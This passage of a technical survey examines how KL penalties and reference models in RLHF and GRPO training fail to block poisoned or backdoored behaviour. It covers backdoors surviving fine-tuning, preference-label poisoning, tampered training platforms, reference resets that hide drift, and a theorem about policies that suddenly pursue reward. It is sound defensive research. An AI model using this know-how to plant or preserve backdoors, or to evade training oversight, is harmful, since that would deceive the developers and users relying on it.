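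The biased model was the reference, and it also wrote the answers used to train the reward model. The researchers sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and paired the best with the worst. In 41% of the pairs only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human labelers produced a similar split, 36% against 1.3%. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's pairs scored an answer with the word above a similar answer without it 76.9% of the time, and the average gap was 0.61. By the bonus formula, that gap alone would raise the share of answers with the word from 19.4% to 99% at any β below about 0.1. The gap between the model's own answers was probably wider, since the ones with the word were also better.

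To test the biased data without the biased model, Hahm's team trained reward models on the same pairs and used them to train two clean models. The word's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in a 3-billion-parameter one. Both are far short of 100%, which suggests that most of the effect came from the biased model. The comparison is loose, because the clean models were smaller, came from other model families, and were measured at the checkpoint with the highest win rate. It also can't separate the effect of starting from a biased policy from the effect of anchoring to one, because the same model was used for both. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether a model would develop such a link between bias and quality without someone training it in.

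Other 2026 papers plant a backdoor first and then check whether ordinary training removes it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) used a poisoning rate of 0.1% in pretraining, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. With the more effective of two poison designs, the backdoor survived all three stages in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and attack success rose with model size. The DPO stage is relevant here because its reference model is normally the model from the previous stage, which in this pipeline already had the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean ones 58.3%, so capability tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

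*Kerkoporta* (2026) planted backdoors in coding agents through supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, which was the only visible sign of the backdoor. A short phase of reinforcement learning with GRPO repaired this damage but left the backdoor in place. For a 4-billion-parameter model, six steps brought the reward on two coding benchmarks back to near the clean level, while the attack succeeded about as often as before.

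These experiments are good evidence that backdoors survive later training, but weak evidence that the penalty is the reason. If the training prompts never contain the trigger, GRPO neither rewards nor penalizes the hidden behavior, whatever the value of β. Clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, but attackers can prepare for that. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that refines a backdoored model so that the backdoor's gradients conflict less with those of later clean training.

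Developers can also lose control of training through the software they run it on. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) tests a platform that looks for preference pairs on a chosen topic and swaps the preferred and rejected answers. The user in the scenario wanted to reduce hate speech, and about a quarter of the 6,192 pairs involved it. When the platform flipped half of those, a GPT-2-based reward model's accuracy fell only from 66.65% to 66.00%. After PPO, language models trained with the tampered rewards generally scored lower on a clean reward model, though the largest of the three did not fit this pattern neatly. All three had fewer than a billion parameters.

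This attack works through the reward model and does not change the reference model. But the platform also loads the reference model and computes the penalty, so a user who relies on the penalty as a defense is trusting the same platform code.

### A clean reference that only imitates

The reference model can be misleading even if nobody attacks it. A language model learns to imitate people by raising the probability of text they wrote, which amounts to minimizing the forward KL from the people to the model. The penalty in reinforcement learning uses the reverse KL, from the policy to the reference model, and a small value of one doesn't guarantee a small value of the other.

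Suppose a group of trusted programmers never uses the obscure package, but the reference model trained to imitate them imports it in 1% of its programs. That error adds only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, to the forward KL, so correcting it would barely reduce the imitation training loss. A policy identical to the reference then has zero divergence from the reference but infinite divergence from the programmers, because they never write the import. Cohen and colleagues prove that the policy and the people can both have arbitrarily small divergence from the reference while the policy's divergence from the people is infinite. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two points close to a third are close to each other.

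They go further in their main theorem and claim that even an ideal imitator leaves room for bad behavior. This imitator considers every program that could be predicting what the people do next. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then shifts weight toward the programs that predict well. They prove that once any simple event happens for the first time, some policy earns close to the maximum reward while staying near this imitator.

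The proof uses a trick with program copies. Take any program the imitator is considering, and write a modified copy that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then switches to pursuing reward. The copy needs some extra code, say Δ bits. Because the event has never happened, the original and the copy have made identical predictions, so no amount of past data can favor one over the other. The copy keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. Added up over all the programs, the imitator gives at least that much probability to the people suddenly pursuing reward after the event. A policy that does so for certain has a divergence of at most

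Δ × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × Δ nats

The extra code has to describe the event, the reward function, a number that fixes how much reward to aim for, and a search for a policy that gets it. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit than the proof supports.)

This limit does not depend directly on the length of the episode or the amount of trusted data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

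How much this matters depends on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues describe the constant part as the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements, which is small compared with a lifetime of data but not with the KL values in this field. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the limit would be about 690 nats, several times what Xu and colleagues measured for a summarization model trained with no penalty at all. With β at 0.05, the penalty would subtract about 35 from the reward. The theorem is more worrying for an agent that acts over millions of tokens, because a total of several hundred nats may be small per token. The limit is also only an upper bound, and the bad policy with the lowest KL may be much closer to the reference model.

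Replacing KL with another measure of distance would not help. Under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even if the reference copies the trusted people perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen's team trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. The base model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the reference for the teacher. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for each student reply, from 0 to 1, and an episode lasted until the transcript reached 256 tokens. They first tried a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to stop this kept the agent from learning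 anything. They then designed a policy network that could not exceed a KL budget per episode, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty message tends to draw an empty reply, which the classifier scores as neutral, and repeated neutral scores of 0.5 add up. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns, because after a few silent exchanges Mixtral itself assigns high probability to more silence, so continuing uses little more of the budget. The teacher also dropped the blank lines between turns, which fit more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it moved in the same direction but couldn't keep the student silent.

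GPT-3.5-turbo then compared transcripts in pairs. It rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 20-nat agents' 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agents' 84.7% of the time. The researchers had dropped one of the four 10-nat runs because it earned much less reward than the others.

A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the reference model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps answering statements such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the data than from the model that imitated them, as the triangle inequality result allows. They could not measure the distance to the people, though, so this conclusion rests on their judgment of what is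 plausible. They also acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal, so the experiment does not test one premise of the theorem.

An agent can use its KL budget the same way for poisoned behavior. Suppose an agent writes ten files in one session, and the reference model uses the obscure package in 1% of first files. If each choice were independent, importing the package in all ten files would use 46 nats of KL. But if the reference model has a 50% chance of using the package again after seeing it in one file, the first file uses 4.6 nats and each of the others 0.69, for a total of about 11. At β = 0.05, that lowers the penalty from 2.3 to 0.54. KL penalties are lower for consistent habits because language models predict that earlier choices will be repeated.

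As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns. If three plausible models give the obscure package probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can ever use it. Under the right settings, the set includes the true model of the people with high probability. When it does, the policy's divergence from the people can't exceed its divergence from the imitator, so a limit on divergence from the imitator also applies to divergence from the people.

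The probabilities now add up to less than one. If the three models put the usual package at 99%, 99.9% and 100%, the imitator gives it 99%, and in the remaining 1% of cases it asks a person what to do. When the plausible models disagree about everything, it always asks. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite sum over an infinite lifetime, so requests become rare, but there may still be many of them. For example, an asking probability of t^(−0.4) at step t satisfies the condition and produces about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

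Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a real language model. A small ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where failure could be catastrophic, since the ensemble might not include the right model. They also expect the method to limit performance, because it discourages anything the demonstrators might not do. The method also assumes that the demonstrators never do the bad thing. If an attacker has slipped the import into the trusted programmers' code, every accurate model of that code will include it.

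### A reference that moves

Developers sometimes replace the reference on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes ProRL, a method whose developers saw RLVR stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence came to dominate the objective. ProRL keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference model to a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimizer's state.

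Each reset starts a new phase, and the optimal policy of one phase becomes the reference for the next:

p_k(y) ∝ p_(k−1)(y) × exp( r(y)/β )

Substituting the formula into itself until it reaches the original reference q gives

p_k(y) ∝ q(y) × exp( k × r(y)/β )

This is the optimum of a single run with β divided by k, which gives the earlier rule for resets. The table extends the earlier example (a bonus of 0.1 at β = 0.1) to a fifth phase and adds the KL divergence. Each phase multiplies the odds of the import by e, or about 2.7.

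| Phase | Share of solutions with the package | KL from that phase's reference | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 13.1% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 29.1% | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 52.7% | 0.12 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 75.2% | 0.11 | 2.39 |

With a fixed reference, the import would have stopped at 5.3%. By the fifth phase, the policy is 2.39 nats from where it started. But the trainer measures divergence only since the last reset, so the value it computes never rises above about 0.12 nats, and a developer watching it would see nothing unusual.

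At the optimum, resetting the reference doesn't change the ratio between equally rewarded responses. But real runs stop short of the optimum, and a reset then makes any drift permanent. In the earlier example, stopping slightly short could at worst raise an unrewarded import from about 2% of programs to 6.5%. With a fixed reference, that limit holds however long the run continues. If the developer resets the reference when the import is at 6.5%, the same shortfall could take it to about 14% in the next phase and about 23% in a third.

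Resets weaken the penalty's pull toward the original reference model's bad habits as much as toward its good ones. Suppose the reference model is the one that used the package in 20% of its passing programs, and the developer deducts 0.1 of reward for each import, with β again at 0.1. One phase lowers the share to 8.4%, and five phases lower it to below 0.2%. A developer who has found a poison may therefore want a moving reference, while one worried about undiscovered poison should want a fixed one.

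The case for moving the reference is that it produces better models. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways of doing this with DPO and two related methods. A hard update copies the policy into the reference after a set number of steps, and a soft update blends the policy's weights into the reference's at every step. On an automated benchmark of general instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ordinary DPO had a win rate of 18.2%, and hard updates every 32 steps raised it to 27.7%. On Reddit summaries, with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated the version with hard updates every 512 steps better than ordinary DPO in 49.4% of comparisons and worse in 41.0%.

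Both kinds of update let the policy move further from its starting point, as the researchers intended. At the same distance from the starting model, their methods scored higher than the ordinary ones on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, and the scores kept rising at distances where the ordinary methods had begun to get worse. But GPT-4 scored five broad qualities, and a change of package would not affect any of those scores. The soft update is also close to having no anchor, because when each step blends in 60% of the policy's weights, a setting that worked well in their experiments, the starting model makes up about 0.01% of the reference after ten steps.

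*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests resetting the reference model with GRPO on Reddit summaries, using a separate reward model as the true measure of quality. Resetting every 200 steps raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and of a half-billion-parameter model from 54.1% to 70.2%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them). On AlpacaFarm's general instructions, resets were about as good as a fixed reference for the two smaller models and worse for the largest (49.2% with resets, 52.8% with a fixed reference).

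The same paper checks the rule that k phases divide β by k. As the rule predicts, a run with resets and β = 0.3 reached about the same training reward after 1,200 steps as a run with a fixed reference and β = 0.06, but its true reward was much higher. Reducing β on a schedule that matched the rule recovered only part of this gain. The paper's explanation is that the later steps of each phase have the same effect as gradient regularization.

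The matching training reward is the relevant result for a poison that the reward model favors. A developer can also use resets without weakening the anchor by raising β, as the researchers did when tuning the one-billion-parameter summarizer. They tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. Multiplying β by the number of phases keeps the limit on a rewarded poison the same as with a fixed reference, while adding resets without raising β loosens it.

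### Defending the reference

Using several reference models is one way to avoid depending on any single one. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) works out exact solutions for this case. Under the forward KL, the solution has the same form as with one reference, except that a combined reference takes its place. For the reverse KL, suppose the objective subtracts β_1 times the divergence from q_1 and β_2 times the divergence from q_2, with β_1 + β_2 = β. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

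p*(y) ∝ q_1(y)^(β_1/β) × q_2(y)^(β_2/β) × exp( r(y)/β )

The optimal policy multiplies the references' probabilities, so a behavior that either reference makes rare stays fairly rare. Suppose one reference uses the obscure package in 20% of passing programs, the other uses it in 0.1%, and the two are otherwise alike. With equal weights, the optimal policy uses it in about 1.6%, compared with 10% if it averaged the two models' probabilities. Adding a second clean reference lowers the share to 0.6%. If any reference gives the package a probability of zero, so does the policy, which resembles the cautious imitator's rule of taking the minimum. This protection requires references with different histories, since models that share poisoned pretraining data may share the poison. Each reference also takes memory and another pass over every response, and a useful skill that one reference lacks becomes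 harder to learn.

A simpler option is to start from the newest checkpoint but anchor to an older model that predates any untrusted data. The penalty then discourages the poisoned behavior. If the starting policy uses the package in 20% of passing programs and the trusted reference uses it in 0.1%, each import initially earns 5.3β less reward than it would with a reference that matched the policy, or 0.26 less at β = 0.05. At the optimum, the share falls to 0.1%. The penalty would not affect a backdoor whose trigger never appears in training.

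The penalty also applies to everything the newer checkpoint has legitimately learned since the reference model. If the two models differ by 0.01 nats per token, the penalty on a 20,000-token response at β = 0.05 is ten times the reward for a correct answer. The developer could shrink β until training works, but that would remove most of the protection. Restricting the penalty to sensitive parts of the response, such as import lines, would penalize less legitimate learning, but the developer would have to guess where the poison is.

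The defenses that Hahm's team tested all change the reward model rather than the reference model. They tried three reward model designs meant to ignore irrelevant features. With one, the word "AI" still appeared in every answer. With the other two, it appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers, but quality improved much less. Their win rates against the biased starting model were 0.64 and 0.70, compared with more than 0.9 for the first. Repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh answers suppressed the word by the fifth round, again with smaller gains in quality. When the reference model ties the poison to good answers, a defense that acts only on the reward has to give up some of the good answers.

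Checking where the reference came from takes less work. A developer can record a cryptographic hash of the approved checkpoint, a short code that changes if the file does, and compare it with the hash of the file the trainer loads. This would expose a platform that swapped the reference, or an unintended reset, if the comparison runs outside the platform's control. It would not reveal a poison already in the approved checkpoint. For planned resets, the developer can keep a frozen copy of the starting model and also log the divergence from it. In the example above, that divergence would have been 2.39 nats, compared with 0.11 under the training penalty.

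Testing the reference for poison directly is harder. *Kerkoporta*'s backdoor activates only in the agent software it targets, and only when a particular scheduling tool is available, so a test in any other setup would miss it. Hahm and colleagues looked for prompts on which a model's answers fall into two distinct groups, one scoring higher than the other. They sampled 512 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the test flagged 50 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one. The most common word pair in the flagged prompts was "can you", the actual trigger. But the test had a false-positive rate of 56% at identifying triggered prompts, and it is designed to detect only poisoned behavior that comes with better answers.

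## Does the penalty in training code match the one in the theory?

The closed-form optimum assumes that training follows the gradient of the reverse KL. Training code can only estimate that divergence from samples, and codebases differ in which estimate they use and where they put it. Some combinations pull the policy toward the reference model much more weakly than the theory assumes, and one doesn't pull it at all.

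### Two ways to code the penalty

The older form, which PPO uses, subtracts β times the log-ratio ln(p/q) from the reward, where p and q are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the sampled response. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average update then follows the reverse KL gradient, so this form matches the theory.

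GRPO leaves the reward alone and adds a separate term to the training loss. Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2026), in *iGRPO*, an extension of the algorithm, set out the standard version. For each sampled token, the term is

β × ( q/p − ln(q/p) − 1 )

where p and q are now the two models' probabilities for that token, given the text before it. As an estimate of the KL it has attractive properties. It is never negative, and its average over the policy's tokens is exactly the reverse KL, because q/p averages to 1 and cancels the −1. It also varies less than the plain log-ratio when the two models are close.

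Its gradient is a different matter. The software that differentiates the loss holds q and the sampled tokens fixed. The derivative of q/p is −(q/p)∇ ln p, and the derivative of −ln(q/p) is ∇ ln p, so each sampled token contributes

( 1 − q/p ) × ∇ ln p

To find the average over the policy's tokens, multiply by p and sum over the vocabulary:

Σ (p − q) ∇ ln p = Σ ∇p − Σ q ∇ ln p = 0 − Σ q ∇ ln p = ∇ KL( q ‖ p )

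The probabilities add up to one, so the sum of ∇p is zero and only the gradient of the forward KL remains. The term's value correctly estimates the reverse KL, but training on it reduces the forward KL. This happens because changing the weights also changes which tokens the policy samples, and differentiating the loss ignores that effect.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this kind of mistake in several open-source projects and papers. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same forward-KL result for GRPO's KL term.

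GRPO's forward KL also differs from the usual one because it compares the two models' next-token distributions at positions in text that the policy wrote. Each token's penalty therefore reflects only the divergence at that token. If importing the obscure package leads the policy to write calls that add another 3 nats, the log-ratio in the reward counts those 3 nats against the import, whereas GRPO's term does not. The worry that the penalty on a 20,000-token response could cancel its whole reward also applies only to the reward form. GRPO divides both the reward signal and the penalty by the response's length, so their balance at any one token does not depend on length.

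Two other combinations are worse. If the code puts the plain log-ratio in the loss, q drops out when the loss is differentiated, and the remaining gradient averages zero. The run still has a β and a logged KL, but the penalty doesn't hold the policy near the reference model. If the code subtracts GRPO's estimate from the reward, the average update is the reverse KL gradient minus the token-level forward KL gradient. Near the reference model, the two gradients nearly cancel. Once a policy has gone from importing the package in 0.1% of programs to 99%, their difference pushes it even further from the reference model.

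Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that half the squared log-ratio is a correct loss term, with the same gradient as the reverse KL when the samples come from the current policy. They report that ProRL, which periodically resets its reference, uses this term. Their proof treats a whole response as a single choice, so code that applies the term token by token still leaves out the effect of an early token on later divergence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a hybrid that logs GRPO's estimate but trains on the gradient of the squared log-ratio.

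### What the GRPO form lets through

For a token that the policy has made more common, 1 − q/p is below 1, so GRPO's coefficient on that token never exceeds β. The log-ratio has no upper bound. Suppose the reference model imports the obscure package in 0.1% of programs and the policy does so in 50%. Each import then lowers the reward by 6.2β under the older form, while GRPO's coefficient is 0.998β. If the reference rate were one in a million, the older form would lower the reward by 13.1β, and GRPO's coefficient would still be about β.

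The total divergences differ in the same way. Lowering the behavior's starting rate from 0.1% to one in a million increases the reverse KL of raising it to 50% from 2.76 nats to 6.2, but leaves the forward KL at 0.69. The forward KL therefore penalizes installing a behavior that the reference model almost never shows about as much as installing one that it shows occasionally.

To see where a poison would settle, suppose that a single token decides the import, and that importing programs earn a bonus b. Let p and q now be the policy's and the reference model's import rates. Training changes the policy's log-odds of importing, ln(p/(1 − p)), under these forces:

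- the bonus pushes up with force b × p(1 − p)
- the log-ratio in the reward pulls back with force β × p(1 − p) × (the change in log-odds from the reference)
- GRPO's loss term pulls back with force β × (p − q)

While the import is still rare, the push is about b × p and GRPO's pull is less than β × p, so any bonus larger than β makes the import spread, however rare it was at first. For the import to reach half of all programs, the bonus must be about 2β under GRPO's term, whatever the starting rate. Under the log-ratio, it must be 6.9β from a starting rate of 0.1% and 13.8β from one in a million. An attacker facing GRPO's term still has to get the behavior sampled, but gets no further advantage from choosing one the reference model already shows fairly often.

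GRPO's term does resist the complete loss of the old behavior, which the log-ratio allows. With a bonus of 1 and β at 0.05, the obscure package settles at about 95% of programs, compared with over 99.9% under the log-ratio. This difference helps a defender little. The resistance is also uneven, because nearly all of it comes from the rare samples that still use the usual package. When the policy imports the obscure package 99% of the time, a program with the usual import gets a coefficient of −98.9, but 92% of groups of eight contain no such program.

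*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports gradient spikes when training with GRPO's estimate, and stable training only with the squared log-ratio. The rare, very large coefficients are a plausible cause of the spikes.

The rare samples also affect the logged KL. In four repeats of a numerical test, Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a narrow bell curve and estimated its KL from a wider one. The true value was 1.134. The log-ratio estimates ranged from 1.126 to 1.135, while GRPO's ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. Reinforcement learning usually narrows a model's distribution, so a chart of GRPO's estimate could understate the drift for long stretches and then jump.

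The penalty works better on unrewarded behavior. With no bonus, both forms stop pulling only when the import rate returns to the reference model's. Near that rate, they pull almost equally hard, but once the rate has risen from 0.1% to 50%, the log-ratio pulls about three and a half times as hard as GRPO's term. GRPO's term therefore does limit slow drift in a choice that no grader scores, at least if β is large enough to outweigh the noise. It gives poor protection against a modest bonus, such as the one a package earns by making the tests slightly easier to pass.

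### Standardized advantages

For each group of responses to a prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the *advantage*, which multiplies the update for every token in the response. The KL term is not standardized. β therefore sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to standardized advantages, and comparing it with the raw reward can be badly misleading.

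Suppose that eight programs all pass and earn 1, except that one imports the obscure package and earns 1 + b. The average is 1 + b/8, so the importing program is 7b/8 above it and the others are b/8 below. The standard deviation is 0.331b. Dividing cancels b:

advantage of the importing program = 0.875b / 0.331b = 2.65

advantage of each other program = −0.125b / 0.331b = −0.38

A bonus of 0.1 and a bonus of 0.0001 give the same update. GRPO's pull on a token can't exceed β, so the penalty on the import could offset an advantage of 2.65 only if β were above 2.65, more than fifty times the 0.05 in Open Instruct. (The advantage is 2.47 in code that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation.)

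The table gives the share of programs that import the package at equilibrium. The reference model imports it 0.1% of the time, all programs pass, and the bonus is 0.1.

| β | Log-ratio subtracted from reward | GRPO's term, raw rewards | GRPO's term, standardized in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 0.73% | 50% | 98% |

The last column would be the same for any bonus above zero. The first column still holds if the trainer subtracts the log-ratio before standardizing, because the reward and the penalty are then divided by the same number. Liu and colleagues recommend that order for this reason. They also recommend leaving a separate KL term unscaled, which keeps its pull on the policy steady but lets the ratio between reward and penalty vary from group to group.

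The distortion is mild when rewards are pass or fail. In a group of eight with some of each, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so a β of 0.05 acts like a raw β of 0.017 to 0.025. When all eight pass, Hatamizadeh and colleagues set the advantages to zero, which leaves only the penalty acting on the choice of package. Graded rewards are more dangerous, such as a small bonus for short programs, the fraction of tests passed, or a judging model's score. As the policy masters its tasks, the large differences between responses disappear, and standardization turns the small differences that remain into a strong signal.

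Liu and colleagues give an example with four rewards of 0.99999 or 1.00001, which become advantages of −0.87 and 0.87. They suggest a minimum standard deviation, perhaps 0.1. With that minimum, a bonus of 0.0001 in the eight-program group gives an advantage of about 0.0009 and a bonus of 0.1 gives 0.875, so the size of the bonus matters again. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe, does not divide by the standard deviation.

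A single standout's advantage also grows with the number of responses in its group. In a group of *n*, it is √(n − 1), which is 5.6 for the groups of 32 that TMax samples. Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare import. If 0.1% of responses import the package, about one in 125 groups of eight contains it, compared with one in 32 groups of 32.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu et al., 2025) derives a related result for GRPO without a KL term. The expected change in a token's logit, the raw score the model converts into a probability, is proportional to the token's current probability, so a rare behavior grows slowly at first even with a large advantage. This delay protects short runs, but the pull of GRPO's KL penalty on a rare token shrinks in the same proportion, so the penalty adds almost nothing to the protection.

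### What the two studies found in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from MATH. They sampled five responses per prompt, scored each against the average of the others without dividing by the standard deviation, and tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Their results followed the gradients closely.

| Estimate and placement | What the average update follows | Training |
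|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| Log-ratio in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| GRPO's estimate in the reward | Reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | Full or partial collapse at every β |
| GRPO's estimate in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

The log-ratio in the loss should have the same effect as no penalty, and it did in the stable Qwen runs. The Llama runs were unstable at every β except 0.1. Shah and colleagues think the cause is noise, since a term that averages zero still varies from batch to batch.

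Between the two stable forms, the log-ratio in the reward gave better models on every test. With β at 0.05, Qwen's relative gain in accuracy averaged 6% on two sets of math problems and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's gain was 16% on math and 4% on science. Accuracy fell as β rose in both forms. Putting each estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and runs that did this also beat GRPO's form.

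They then measured Qwen's forward KL from the base model and its entropy on math problems and biology questions. Forward KL was lower with GRPO's term, as the derivation predicts, and entropy was lower with the log-ratio in the reward. They did not report the reverse KL, which would rise most if the policy had acquired behavior new to the reference model.

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on about 7,300 math prompts, using eight responses per prompt, standardized advantages and β = 0.5. The table gives average scores on math benchmarks and on general reasoning benchmarks.

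| | 7 billion, math | 7 billion, general | 1.5 billion, math | 1.5 billion, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No KL term | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| Log-ratio in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| Squared log-ratio in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| GRPO's estimate in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

Putting the log-ratio in the loss again worked about as well as using no penalty. In the 7-billion-parameter run, the model trained this way also ended further from the reference model than the one trained without a penalty, so a developer could have reported a β of 0.5 for the model that had drifted more.

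The other two terms restrained the policy. Each roughly halved the 7-billion-parameter model's gain on math and removed most of its gain on general reasoning. Developers choose a small β to limit this loss. At the same β, the squared log-ratio held the policy closer to the reference model than GRPO's term did, as measured by both the logged KL and the gap in log-probabilities. The runs with GRPO's term had higher reward in the early and middle stages, and their rewards and response lengths varied more.

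The studies seem to disagree about which form produces the better model. Shah and colleagues favor the true reverse KL gradient, while GRPO's term scores slightly higher in Liu and colleagues' table. The second comparison is weak because the gaps are 0.1 to 1.8 points and the table has no error margins. Its β was also high enough that any tighter anchor would hurt performance. I would put more weight on the first, which averaged its final evaluations over three seeds, though it tested accuracy on a few benchmarks. For security, the more useful result is that GRPO's term holds the policy less tightly at the same β, and theory and experiment agree on this.

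The match weakens further when the copy of the model that generates samples lags behind the policy. Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the KL in the loss usually don't apply the standard probability-ratio correction to the KL term in this case. If the import rate was 1% in the sampling copy and is now 3%, the penalty acts on a third as many imports as it should, so it is weakened most on the behavior that is growing fastest. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that every sample-based estimate becomes biased in this situation.

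A small penalty can still stabilize training there. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with β at 0.005 and sampling copies 5, 10 or 20 updates behind. Either stable form of the penalty kept training steady in settings where runs without a penalty became unstable. But a penalty this weak would do little against a poison. By the bonus formula, a reward difference of 0.05 would be enough to multiply the odds of a behavior by about 22,000, even under the exact reverse KL.

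### An experiment on unchecked behavior

Both studies measured accuracy, rewards and overall divergence, but neither counted how often a feature that the grader ignored appeared. The claim that GRPO's term is weaker at limiting drift in such features therefore rests on the derivation and on the overall drift in Liu and colleagues' runs.

A direct test would start from a coding model fine-tuned to import a harmless marker package at a known rate, with tests that accept programs whether or not they import it. The researchers would then train the model in three settings, with the log-ratio in the reward, with GRPO's term, and with no penalty, and count how many passing programs import the package on new tasks of the same kind. With a starting rate of 2%, 10,000 passing programs would include about 200 imports, with a sampling error of about 14, so a rise to 3% would be easy to see. Each setting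 would need several runs, because drift is random and varied widely between Li and colleagues' repeated runs. If the theory holds, the rate should stay near 2% with either penalty and scatter across the unpenalized runs.

The second part would add a bonus between β and 6.9β, where the two forms should give very different results. With a starting rate of 0.1%, β at 0.05 and a bonus of 0.2, the package should settle at about 5% under the log-ratio and 75% under GRPO's term with raw rewards. Running GRPO's term again with standardized advantages would show whether the bonus stops mattering, as the arithmetic implies. The researchers would need to sweep β and compare runs that reached the same pass rate, because the same β constrains the model by a different amount in each form. Otherwise a form could look safer only because the model trained with it had learned less.

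A first check could use saved responses from runs like these, with no new training. It would take a few dozen features that the answer checker ignores, such as a stock opening phrase or a choice of notation, and compare their rates among correct answers before and after training. Some of those features would help the model reach the right answer, so a consistent difference between the two forms of the penalty across many features would be stronger evidence than a change in any one.

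## Has the penalty stopped poisons in experiments?

Many published attacks on preference training succeeded even though the training method included a reference model. The penalty may still have weakened those backdoors, but measuring by how much requires testing more than one value of the penalty's weight, β. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) varied β in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* and found that a smaller value made the backdoor stronger. The available attack on training with verifiable rewards may have been run without a penalty.

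### Poisoned preference data

Much of this work builds on two 2024 papers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues attacked RLHF by injecting poisoned preference pairs. Rando and Tramèr reversed the labels on some pairs so that a model trained with PPO would comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that the PPO attack needed at least 4% of the data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, gives about 5% for a universal backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters and describes RLHF as somewhat robust. PPO's objective normally includes the KL penalty, but the poison rate alone doesn't show whether it made the attack harder.

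Pathmanathan's team ran the same kind of label-reversing attack on DPO. They used 42,537 preference pairs about harmlessness and three 7-billion-parameter models, with β at 0.1 in most runs. They poisoned random pairs in some runs and, in others, the pairs with the most influence on training, which they identified using a model already trained on the clean data. Their main result was that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, was enough for the attack to work on DPO, compared with 4% for PPO.

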